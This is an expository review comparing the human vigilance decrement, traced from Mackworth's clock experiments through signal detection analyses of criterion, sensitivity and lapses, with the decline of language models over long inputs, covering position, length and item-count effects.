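# Vigilance decrement in human monitoring and the decline of language models over long inputs

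## Long watches and long inputs: what is being compared

People who watch for rare signals detect a smaller share of them the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the Second World War. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, have a weakness that looks related. They use information less reliably when a text is very long, when the relevant part is near the middle, or when the text contains many separate items to judge. Engineers often describe this weakness in words taken from human psychology, such as attention, focus and fatigue.

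Vigilance decrement was noticed among radar operators on British patrol aircraft, who flew long sorties over the Bay of Biscay searching for German submarines. Late in a watch, they sometimes failed to report a blip that had appeared on the screen. Similarly, a language model might receive several hundred pages of maintenance records, including a one-line instruction to keep a certain valve shut, and then recommend opening the valve. In both cases the information was available but went unused. Whether the two declines are similar in other ways depends on what causes each one and what exactly researchers measure.

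### The Mackworth clock

The radar operators were extensively trained and obviously motivated, but they still missed more and more signals, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter mainly about tank crews. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that Norman Mackworth took on the problem in 1943 and built a laboratory task that kept the monotony of the radar screen and little else.

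*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the set-up. A pointer six inches long moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Observers had to report when it made a double jump, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once for every hundred steps. Some observers sat for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with half an hour's rest between. Two more groups also did the two-hour watch, one while waiting for instructions by telephone and the other while also watching a display of an aircraft supposedly heading into a danger zone.

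According to the National Academies, observers' detection of the double jumps fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of the watch and more slowly over the remaining hour and a half.

A double jump is easy to see, but it is hard to keep looking for one when ninety-nine steps in a hundred need no response. Hemmerich and colleagues include this rarity in their definition of vigilance, the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli, as when driving down an empty, straight highway. They distinguish it from sustained attention, which requires continuous active processing, as when driving through a city at rush hour. By that definition, searching a long report for one fact is not a vigilance task, and much of the research on long inputs to language models looks more like that search than like vigilance.

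### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

The hit rate is the share of signals that an observer reports. It cannot distinguish an accurate observer from one who reports everything, so researchers also need the false-alarm rate, the share of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure how well the observer tells signals from non-signals and, separately, how much evidence the observer demands before reporting. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) dates the theory's adoption by vigilance researchers to the early 1960s.

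The theory assumes that every event produces some amount of evidence in the observer, and that the amount varies from event to event. For non-signals the evidence follows a bell curve. For signals it follows a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres: zero at the midpoint, and higher for a stricter observer. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, then:

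d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose an observer has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Since z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is about 2.93 and c is about 0.18. (Older studies often give β, a different index of the same readiness to report, in place of c.)

If the hit rate is 0.83 an hour later, several quite different changes could explain it, and the false-alarm rate helps tell them apart. The numbers below are invented examples, calculated from the formulas.

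| State of the observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.90 | 0.050 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Demands more evidence | 0.83 | 0.024 | 2.93 | 0.51 |
| Tells signals from non-signals less well | 0.83 | 0.094 | 2.27 | 0.18 |
| Takes in nothing, and reports nothing, for 8 percent of events | 0.83 | 0.046 | 2.64 | 0.37 |

The last row shows lapses, moments when the observer is not taking in the display, so responses do not depend on it. This observer still judges events as well as before when taking in the display, but both measures change. Klein and Feltmate similarly note that in real data, an observer who stops responding for part of a watch is hard to distinguish from one who has adopted a stricter criterion and lost sensitivity. Researchers have long disputed which of these changes happens to people on watch.

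When signals are rare, a low false-alarm rate can also produce more false reports than correct ones. On Mackworth's clock, a rate of 0.05 would mean about 59 false reports in 20 minutes, against 11 correct ones.

### How a language model takes in text

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer sequence. The context is the whole sequence, including both the text supplied by people or other programs and the text the model has produced so far. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can accept. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the claimed windows of modern long-context models as 128,000 tokens or more,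 which is roughly a full-length novel.

The step that matters most here is attention. To compute its next output, the model gives each token in the context a score for its relevance to the current position. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that token j receives the weight

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Every weight is therefore positive, and the weights sum to one. The model mixes the information from those tokens in these proportions. It does this many times in parallel and over many layers, so no single weight measures how much a token affected the output.

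The formula gives even an irrelevant token a little weight, and whatever weight a new token receives reduces the shares of the others. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. The metaphor fits in that a longer context divides the budget among more tokens, but it misleads by suggesting that the budget runs down with use. The full budget of one is available at every step, at token 100,000 as at token 100.

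In models that write text from left to right, the calculation at each token uses only that token and earlier ones. (Anthropic's description of every token attending to every other is looser than this.) So a question on page 300 of a document cannot affect how the model processes page 5, while a question placed before the document can affect how it processes every page.

A language model also has no clock, and it computes nothing between messages. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, describe it as being in "temporal isolation" during this standby. A user may take ten minutes to type one line or a second to paste in a chapter, but the model receives only the tokens, with no record of the time unless someone writes a timestamp into the text. Models can still infer duration from length. Wang and colleagues gave six models pairs of chatbot answers of very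 different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate. The models chose correctly 67 to 92 percent of the time without any hint, and 93 to 100 percent when given the token counts. But they were inferring this from the text, as anyone could from a transcript years later, and the calculation for a 50,000-token context is the same whether it built up in a minute or over a month.

Time on task, or how long a person has been doing a task without a break, has no direct counterpart in a language model. An experimenter can change the number of events in a human observer's two-hour watch, or lengthen the watch and keep the number of events the same, but can change only the text given to a model.

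### Position, length and number of items

Researchers have found that models get worse with long inputs in three ways, which everyday descriptions tend to run together.

The position effect means that how well a model uses information depends on where the information appears in the context. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, moved the passage that answered a question to different places in the input and found that models used it best when it was at the very beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle.

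The length effect, often called context rot, is a fall in accuracy as the context grows while the task stays the same. Anthropic reports that it occurs in all models and that the decline is gradual.

The item-count effect is a fall in accuracy as one input contains more separate items to judge. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested sixteen models on eight simple tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They kept only items that all the models they compared had judged correctly one at a time, gave each model between 2 and 2,000 of these items together, and asked for a total. The success rate fell slightly at 20 to 100 items and noticeably above 200, and was below 20 percent at 2,000.

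These effects usually occur together, since a longer text has more middle and more items make a text longer. Zhang and colleagues separated position from length by placing a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of filler text, in contexts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition. When the filler consisted of other maths problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of the problems placed at the end, at both 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. It solved 84 percent of those placed in the middle at 8,000 tokens, but only 8 percent at 64,000. A single figure for this model's "context rot" would therefore mean very little, because the effect of length depended on where the problem was placed.

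Models also differ a great deal. With the same filler, five of the nine stayed within six percentage points of their end-position accuracy at every length. Some of the failures may also be unlike an operator overlooking a blip, because the model may have solved the wrong problem. Among the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76 percent of the wrong answers from the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 percent at the end.

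The number of items in an input looks like the closest parallel to the length of a watch, because the model has to judge one event after another. Chen and colleagues conclude that item count matters more than input length. However, they counted an answer as correct only if the total was exactly right. A model that misjudged one item in a thousand, at a constant rate and with no errors cancelling out, would get the total right 82 percent of the time with 200 items and 14 percent of the time with 2,000. Accuracy on totals can therefore collapse even if the model judges later items as well as earlier ones. The vigilance decrement is by definition a decline in later judgments, in which a signal in the second hour is less likely to get a response than the same signal in the first ten minutes.

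The measures also differ in that scores based on solved problems or exact totals have no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate sensitivity and criterion. To compare a model with a human observer on sensitivity and criterion, an experimenter has to give the model a long series in which a few items are signals, and record both its correct detections and its false alarms.

### Similar curve, similar remedy, shared cause

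Claims that people and models decline "in the same way" can mean three things of very different strength.

Similar curves are weak evidence of any deeper similarity between two declines, because many unrelated processes fall off with time or quantity. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) use "cognitive fatigue" for the way nine fairly small models deteriorate as they generate long texts. Their fatigue index combines how much attention weight still goes to the original prompt, how far the model's internal state has drifted from where the prompt left it, and whether the model's uncertainty about the next token has left a normal range. The index tracks falling quality well and could be useful for monitoring. However, none of it comes from measurements on tired people, and Marwah and colleagues say that the axioms behind it are not "a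 mechanistic theory" of why the decline occurs, so "fatigue" here is a label for the curve.

The remedies look similar. Shalev reports that a break after the first half hour brought Mackworth's observers back to full performance, and a user whose long conversation with a model has gone wrong can often get a better answer by starting a new one. But the break acts on the observer, whereas the new conversation helps by removing text from the model's input. Pausing and returning to the same conversation leaves that input unchanged.

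A shared cause is a single process that produces both declines. To show that the two declines share a cause, researchers would have to identify the process, vary it in people and in models, and find that both declines change with it. For instance, if both came from a capacity that work uses up and rest refills, a longer rest would help both. But a model computes nothing while it waits, so it is hard to see how rest could help it.

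Research on the position effect gives an example of how to test a cause. Models use information best when it is at the start or end of an input, much as people recalling a list best remember the first and last items. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper that shares its main title, *Lost in the Middle*, with the one from 2023, trained models from scratch on two simple tasks from human memory research. One demands even recall of the whole input and the other favours the most recent part. The pattern appeared, and because they controlled the training, they could tie it to the demands of the tasks, along with some features of how such models compute. Their evidence is only about models, and it concerns memory for lists rather than keeping watch.

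For someone deciding how to present a warning, the three claims support different inferences from people to models. If the cause of the decline is shared, a finding about people gives good reason to expect the same in models before anyone has tested it. If only the remedy is similar, a designer can use that remedy in both settings but has no grounds to assume that another will carry over. If only the curves are similar, the similarity at most suggests what to test.

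## What declines when people keep watch

Researchers need to know what declines in people before they can test whether models decline for the same reason. The visible change in Norman Mackworth's clock test was a fall in detections, which was steepest in the first half hour. Other laboratories soon found similar declines, though at different detection rates. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three early curves, all for displays with about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate falls from about 85 percent to about 75. In the other two, it falls from roughly 67 and 72 percent to just above 50, one over two hours and the other over 80 minutes.

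The size and timing of the fall depend heavily on the task. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley note in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that it sometimes begins within five minutes. They also list experiments in which people watched for particular pairs of digits. In one, where at most 2 percent of the pairs were signals, the hit rate dropped by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. In a set of experiments from 1984, where at most 10 percent of the pairs were signals, it dropped by at least 10 points from the first 20 minutes to the next 20. One version of the 1984 task produced a gradual rise, but later experimenters could not reproduce it.

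People on watch also slow down. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers watched a Mackworth clock for double jumps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Over the session they missed more double jumps and took longer to press the button. They were best at catching double jumps and avoiding false reports when they responded quickly to the light. So whatever changes during a watch seems to affect several kinds of response at once. But slower responses, like fewer hits, could reflect either a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion.

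### Stricter or less sensitive

Until the early 1960s most researchers paid little attention to false alarms, treating them as guesses and lowering the hit rate to allow for correct guesses. At a symposium in 1961, the Cambridge psychologist Donald Broadbent presented an experiment he had done with Margaret Gregory in which observers rated their confidence in each judgment. The ratings fit signal detection theory rather than the guessing account. Broadbent said he strongly suspected that the decline during a watch came from a shifting criterion and that d′ stayed the same.

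In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded from experiments with auditory and visual signals that observers became stricter about reporting signals as time on task increased. In the same year, J. Mackworth (not the inventor of the clock) and Taylor found instead that sensitivity fell. Their observers watched a continuously moving clock hand and reported brief pauses in its movement. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even when observers knew how the signals were distributed over time. It also fell in a forced-choice version, which a stricter criterion cannot explain, because observers had to pick one of the alternatives offered and so could not miss a signal through reluctance to report it.

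Klein and Feltmate point out that the observers in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 study showed no fall in hits, which is what a theory of the vigilance decrement has to explain. So Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and observers had to say whether each flash was slightly brighter than usual and whether they were sure. Again d′ did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that people lose sensitivity only in tasks that need difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had seen d′ fall in both easy and hard versions of their task, with values from 3.0 down to 1.0, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range. Klein and Feltmate also note that Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded about every five seconds, while those in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 study responded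 about once a minute or less.

In 1970 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence with Kristofferson. They found more than ten studies in which sensitivity (d′) did not fall. In five others, Mackworth or Taylor had found a fall with the continuous clock. Mackworth had also compared that clock with the original jumping clock, the task that started the field, and found that d′ fell only on the continuous clock.

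Swets returned to the question in 1977 with about 30 more studies. A stricter criterion almost always accounted for at least part of the fall in hits, and often for all of it. Where d′ fell by a statistically significant amount, it fell by about 20 percent. A common explanation for the stricter criterion is that observers start by expecting more signals than there are and adjust as they learn how rare signals are.

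### Fast events and remembered standards

In a 1979 paper, Raja Parasuraman reviewed earlier studies and concluded that sensitivity (d′) fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate. In a successive task, the observer has to compare each event with a remembered standard, as when both lights on a display are slightly dimmer than usual. In what he called a simultaneous task, the event itself contains everything needed for the judgment, as when one of the two lights is dimmer than the other.

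He tested the rule on four groups of listeners, who heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three blocks of 15 minutes. For two groups, each sound was a burst of noise, and the signal was a tone within the noise. For the other two, each sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder tone, so they had to remember how loud the ordinary one was. Hit and false-alarm rates fell together in all four groups, as they do when observers become stricter. But d′ fell only in the group that judged loudness at 30 sounds a minute.

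The noise, rather than the lack of anything to remember, may have prevented a decline in the other task, so Parasuraman ran a second experiment with lights and no noise. Hit rates fell in all three versions, but d′ fell only when the signal was a dimming of both lights, which observers could recognise only from memory.

The rule also fits some earlier results. In Broadbent and Gregory's 1965 experiment, observers had to judge flashes against a remembered brightness, but the flashes came only about 17 times a minute. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, which is fast, but the signal was one disk larger than the rest, so observers could compare the disks with one another. Neither pair of researchers found a fall in d′. Parasuraman claimed only that the sensitivity losses he knew of were confined to tasks combining speed and memory, not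 that the combination always reduces sensitivity.

In a 1995 meta-analysis, See, Howe, Warm and Dember combined the results of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition where they could, they subtracted the sensitivity score in the last period of the watch from the score in the first, then divided the difference by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The mean effect was 0.71, which means that the average loss was large relative to the noise in the measurements. It does not mean that d′ fell by 0.71, and it cannot be converted directly into a number of missed signals.

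The table gives their results by type of task, as Klein and Feltmate reprint them, with the number of conditions in brackets. Sensory signals are physical changes, such as in brightness, and cognitive signals involve letters, digits or other symbols.

| Task | Event rate | Sensory signals | Cognitive signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Simultaneous | High | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
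| Successive | Low | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| Successive | High | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

(The cells contain 136 conditions and average about 0.64 when weighted by their number, slightly less than the overall figure.)

The results in this table contradict Parasuraman's rule. The largest loss is in slow simultaneous tasks with sensory signals, where he would have expected none, although that figure comes from only seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that people lose sensitivity in many more situations than researchers had thought. Event rate still mattered, but its effect depended on the task. Losses were much larger at faster event rates in successive sensory tasks and simultaneous cognitive tasks, and slightly smaller in the other two combinations.

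Memory's special role may also depend partly on how researchers score responses. Many count a response as correct only if it arrives before a deadline, and comparing something with a remembered standard may take longer than comparing two things on a screen. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) had 57 students watch pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes, after adjusting the display time for each person to make the simultaneous and successive versions equally hard. The decline was steeper in the successive version only when responses had a deadline. Eye tracking showed growing delays in both versions, especially between looking at the second letter and responding. If observers miss the deadline more often in the memory task as they slow down, that could explain its steeper decline without assuming that it uses up extra mental resources.

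### How few false alarms can imitate a loss of sensitivity

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) made a more basic objection, that modern vigilance tasks are often so short or easy that observers make hardly any false alarms. An observer who becomes stricter should make fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but a false-alarm rate near zero has almost no room to fall. The hit rate drops while the measured false-alarm rate barely moves, so the formula for d′ gives a lower sensitivity even if the observer has only become stricter.

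Suppose an observer starts a watch with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, which gives a d′ of 3.61. Later the observer demands more evidence, and the hit rate falls to 0.70. If sensitivity has not changed, the false-alarm rate must have fallen to about 0.001. But each block contains only 200 non-signals, so the expected number of false alarms in the later block is 0.2, and about four times out of five there will be none.

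A false-alarm rate of zero makes d′ infinite, so the experimenter has to replace the zero. A standard correction is to count half a false alarm, which makes the rate 0.5/200, or 0.0025.

| | Start of the watch | Later, true values | Later, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| d′ | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.33 |
| c | 0.52 | 1.28 | 1.14 |

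The experimenter would report that sensitivity fell by 0.28, although it did not change, and would also underestimate how much stricter the observer became. If the observer made one false alarm in the later block, the rate would be 0.005 and d′ would be 3.10, which is even further from the true value. With only 200 non-signals and a hit rate of 0.70, no number of false alarms would give the correct d′.

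A different correction, which adds half an event to every count in both blocks, makes the error smaller. If each block also contained 20 signals, the false loss would be about 0.12. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which this method worked well when false alarms were rare. A′, an index of sensitivity that many researchers preferred because it supposedly avoids assumptions about bell curves, did much worse in the same simulations. It fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, whatever the true sensitivity.

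Thomson and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment in which false alarms were more common. People saw a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the other group, some named animals without four legs, and these lures were as frequent as the targets. When the analysis included all the non-targets, both groups became stricter and seemed to lose sensitivity. When it included only targets and lures, the group that saw lures still became stricter, but its sensitivity did not fall.

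Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that the experiment could not support this conclusion, partly because of its setting. The task lasted only 12 minutes, it used word meanings when most evidence on sensitivity comes from sensory tasks, and participants did it online, in whatever place and company they chose. Hancock and Szalma, both among these critics, later gave the same task to 130 people in a laboratory (*Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, 2019). They replicated the original results when they used nonparametric or corrected measures, so the online setting mattered less than the critics had feared.

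Fraulini and colleagues' main technical objection was that ordinary words, lures and targets form three groups, while signal detection theory in its usual form has two. Three groups mean three sensitivities, one for each pair, and possibly two criteria, but Thomson and colleagues had measured only one of the sensitivities. Fraulini and colleagues added that the many ordinary words would still have used up the mental resources that people need to tell targets from lures. That seems to weaken their case, because it predicts that sensitivity for targets against lures would fall, and Thomson and colleagues looked for that fall and did not find it.

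They also cited See and colleagues' meta-analysis as strong evidence that the loss is real. But if low false-alarm rates push the estimates in many studies in the same direction, averaging the studies does not remove the error. Finding the loss with both d′ and A′ adds little support, since a shift in criterion can lower both.

Still, the artefact cannot explain every reported loss. Most of Mackworth and Taylor's conditions in 1963 produced plenty of false alarms, and Parasuraman asked his listeners for confidence ratings, which give more information than a yes or no. Fraulini and colleagues accepted that low false-alarm rates limit the method and that a shifting criterion may contribute to the decrement. Klein and Feltmate think that many apparent losses of sensitivity could be artefacts, but that it would be unwarranted to reject them all.

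Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result might also have occurred because people looked away at the wrong moment more often and had to guess. More guesses mean more wrong answers, even if eyesight and judgment are as good as before.

### Lapses

Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, when they suggested studying observers' decisions about whether to attend to the display. Nobody tested it properly for decades, because an ordinary experiment measures only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Those two rates aren't enough to separate sensitivity, criterion, how often the observer lapses, and what the observer does during a lapse, all of which may change at once.

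One solution is to vary the strength of the signal. Suppose observers have to report when the gap between two dots is wider than some standard. Plotting the share of "yes" responses against the width of the gap produces an S-shaped curve, known as a psychometric curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses change its ends. An attentive observer would hardly ever miss an enormous gap, so if people miss more of them later in the watch, they are probably lapsing more often.

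Gyles and colleagues write this as an equation. The probability of a "yes" to an event of strength R is

p(yes) = (1 − φ) Φ((R − κ)/τ) + φπ

where φ is the lapse rate, κ is the criterion on the scale of the stimulus, τ is the random noise in the observer's judgment, and π is the probability of saying yes during a lapse. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. More noise means lower sensitivity.

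McCarley and Yamani (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, gave the gap task to 99 young adults in a 20-minute watch. Each person saw too few signals to fit a separate curve, so the researchers used a statistical model that combined data across people, and compared the first four minutes with the last four. Their full paper, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), concludes that all three accounts are right, because people became stricter about reporting signals, lost sensitivity and lapsed more often.

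The sensitivity part of this result has not held up well. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted psychometric curves to existing data from 553 people on a test in which an arrow occasionally appeared slightly out of place. An earlier analysis of a large data set from the test had found a clear fall in sensitivity (A′). They found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's observers had lost some of their memory of the standard gap but perceived as well as before. This is close to Parasuraman's idea that the difficulty lies in remembering the standard.

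A later preprint makes that explanation less likely. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement: Changes in Bias, Lapse rate, and Guess Rate, But Not Sensitivity*, 356 people again compared the gap between two dots with a standard. The experiment used 40 events a minute and a noisy display to encourage a loss of sensitivity. People became stricter about saying yes, lapsed more often and said yes less often when they lapsed, but the statistical comparison gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The preprint also reanalyzes an earlier study that had apparently found such a loss, and attributes that finding to a model that did not properly describe how people were responding.

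Other recent experiments have had mostly similar results. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, a preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), found that a stricter criterion and lapses accounted for most of the decrement. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge every image in a stream as short or long, so that failures to respond could be told apart from "short" judgments. Over time people adopted a stricter criterion and failed to respond more often, but d′ did not change reliably. The failures to respond did not explain the stricter criterion. This does not rule out lapses, since someone whose mind has wandered can keep pressing the "short" button.

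Gyles and colleagues used numbers instead of dots to test whether the same changes occur when the difficulty isn't perceptual. They asked people to imagine monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit readings appeared. Readings were around 490 during normal activity and around 510 during an attack, with a lot of overlap, so people had to estimate the average and decide whether it was above 500. Attacks made up 20 percent of events, and the watch lasted 12 minutes. The analysis covered 180 people.

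Hit rates and false-alarm rates each fell by about one percentage point from the first four minutes to the last four, too little to be clear evidence of any decline. But in the model, the estimated lapse rate rose from about 5 to 7 percent, and the estimated probability of saying yes during a lapse fell from 0.70 to 0.56. People's judgments also became slightly less noisy, perhaps because they got better at averaging or took in more of the four numbers. This partly cancelled the effect of the lapses. The criterion did not shift. Gyles and colleagues think this may be because the instructions gave people an exact number, 500, which is easier to remember than a brightness or distance.

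Small average effects can still matter for obvious signals. By these estimates, the chance of missing a signal that any attentive person would notice rose from about 1.5 percent to about 3 percent. These are rough figures, calculated from group averages by multiplying the lapse rate by the probability of saying no during a lapse. Better judgment cannot prevent these misses, because people do not judge the signal during a lapse.

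The experiment may also understate the problem. Gyles and colleagues excluded 20 people whose d′ was below 0.25 in any block, some of whom may have lapsed the most. Signals were also far more common than in most real monitoring. Gyles and colleagues give this as one possible reason their effects were much smaller than the 35-point fall in the experiment with pairs of digits, where at most 2 percent of events were signals. On Mackworth's clock, no more than about 1 percent of the steps were signals, and the watch could last two hours.

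## Why people's detection falls, and what restores it

A stricter criterion and more frequent lapses describe how detection changes during a watch, but they don't explain why. Klein and Feltmate point out that signal detection theory gives no reason for an observer to demand more evidence after half an hour. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still call the cause of the decrement a central question after more than 75 years.

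In Norman Mackworth's early experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling observers how well they were doing reduced or eliminated the decrement. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. A good explanation has to account for both results. Later experimenters have tested breaks, feedback and rewards in ways designed to distinguish between the explanations.

### Five explanations

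The most widely accepted explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource. Judging one event after another is hard work and gives the observer no chance to recover, so they begin to miss signals. If this is right, harder tasks should produce steeper declines and rest should restore performance. Extra motivation might raise overall performance, but it should not stop the decline, because a more motivated observer draws on the same limited resource and may use it up faster.

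Psychologists often leave "resource" undefined. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, link it to the brain's energy supply. Neurons run mainly on glucose from the blood, and neighbouring cells called astrocytes keep a small reserve as glycogen, which neurons can use when the blood supplies too little glucose. The decrement would then occur because this reserve runs down. Several studies found that blood flow in the brain slows as detection declines, which fits the idea, but it would probably also slow if observers were just putting in less effort. Hemmerich and colleagues add that low blood sugar has sometimes failed to impair sustained attention. Glycogen might be making up for the missing glucose, but nobody has shown that glucose or glycogen causes the decrement.

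Evidence on task difficulty is also mixed. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to remember locations than when they had to remember other information. Other studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review found that such a memory load made no difference.

Some psychologists think detection falls because watching is monotonous and demands too little, so people carry on mechanically or let their minds wander. If so, a more varied or engaging task should reduce the decrement, and unrelated thoughts should become more common with time on task. The depletion theory predicts fewer such thoughts, because daydreaming needs the same resource as watching. People do report more of them as a watch goes on, and some experiments have found that making the task more engaging or variable improves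 detection. But people also find vigilance tasks tiring and stressful, which is odd if the tasks demand too little.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who later questioned the evidence for a loss of sensitivity, combined the two ideas in their resource-control theory. They proposed that the total attentional resource stays constant, but the mind drifts towards its own concerns by default. Executive control, the ability to keep one's thoughts and actions in line with a goal, holds attention on the task. As this control weakens during a watch, mind-wandering takes up more of the resource. The theory therefore predicts that executive control and detection fall together, and that detection does not decline in people whose control holds up.

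Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed the opportunity-cost model, in which detection falls without anything running down or weakening. People can use their attention for only a few things at once, so watching a screen means giving up other things they could be thinking about. When the alternatives seem worth more than the watch, continuing feels like effort, and people shift some of their attention elsewhere. The model predicts that people can keep up their performance without rest if the task remains valuable enough to them. It could also explain why Mackworth's exhortations failed, since being told to concentrate does not make the task more valuable to the observer.

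The common explanation for a stricter criterion is that observers start out expecting too many signals and then lower their expectations. In a more specific version, called probability matching, they report less often until their reports roughly equal the signals in number.

### Breaks and interruptions

Early experiments confirmed that interruptions help. In one, observers monitored a Mackworth clock while pressing a button at flashes of light. A second group did the same task with a 30-second interruption every five minutes, and their detections fell and their responses slowed much less over the session than the first group's. In another experiment, which measured only response times, people slowed down over 40 to 50 minutes. An interruption after 40 minutes made them faster again, and a longer interruption helped more.

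The benefit of longer interruptions is consistent with a resource that recovers with time. It is harder to see how 30 seconds could restore much of what five minutes of work had used up, although defenders of depletion argue that some recovery is possible that quickly.

In *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011), Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras tested whether an interruption needs to be restful to help. They asked people to remember some digits while doing a visual vigilance task. Performance declined steeply in people who had to recall the digits only at the end, but not in those who also had to recall them occasionally during the task. The occasional recall was extra work, so it is unlikely to have restored a depleted resource. Ariga and Lleras suggested instead that the mind gradually stops responding to a goal that never changes, much as people stop noticing a constant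 sound, and that briefly switching to another goal restores the response to the original one.

This would also explain why a telephone call, like a rest, could help Mackworth's observers. Expectancy explains neither remedy very well, because an observer who has learned that signals are rare still knows it after a break.

Not every pause helps, though. In the feedback experiments described below, the comparison groups paused for ten seconds after about every minute and a half of work, and their performance still declined. The pauses may have been too short, or the countdown to the next block, which filled the screen, may have kept people's minds on the task.

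The effect of short breaks is also hard to measure with this kind of task. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* notes that detection tasks measure attention less reliably than tests that require constant responses, because rare signals produce few responses. An experiment could easily miss a small benefit, and a small experiment could find a benefit by chance.

### Feedback

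The depletion account and its rivals predict different effects of feedback. Feedback might encourage people to try harder, which would raise their performance throughout the task. But if a resource is running out, their performance should still decline about as fast as it does without feedback.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested this with students in three experiments. Every second or so, a grey character flashed for 40 milliseconds on a patterned background. Students pressed a key if it was a zero and did nothing if it was a D or a backward D. Each block had 90 characters, 15 of them zeros. After each block, one group saw a score, their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate, and the other saw only that the block had ended. Both groups then waited ten seconds.

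The first experiment had 595 students and five blocks lasting about nine minutes in total. The hit rate, as estimated by the statistical model, fell by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last without feedback, and by about 2 points with it. Sensitivity (d′) showed the same pattern. Some of the benefit came from a jump in the feedback group's performance after they saw their first score. From the second block on, their performance also declined, but more slowly than that of the group without feedback.

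In the second experiment, 99 students did ten blocks over 18 minutes. The estimated fall in hits was about 23 points without feedback and 7 with it. Each block had only 75 non-signals, and the researchers replaced false-alarm rates of zero with 0.01, so the measured changes in d′ may partly be the artefact that Thomson and colleagues described. The difference in hits does not depend on that correction.

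Depletion does not easily explain these results, since both groups had the same pauses and the feedback group presumably worked at least as hard. Robison and colleagues conclude that people were allocating their attention differently, not running out of it. They mention that depletion could still explain the results if performance suffers only once the resource drops below some level and feedback keeps people investing enough to stay above it. Their experiments cannot rule that out.

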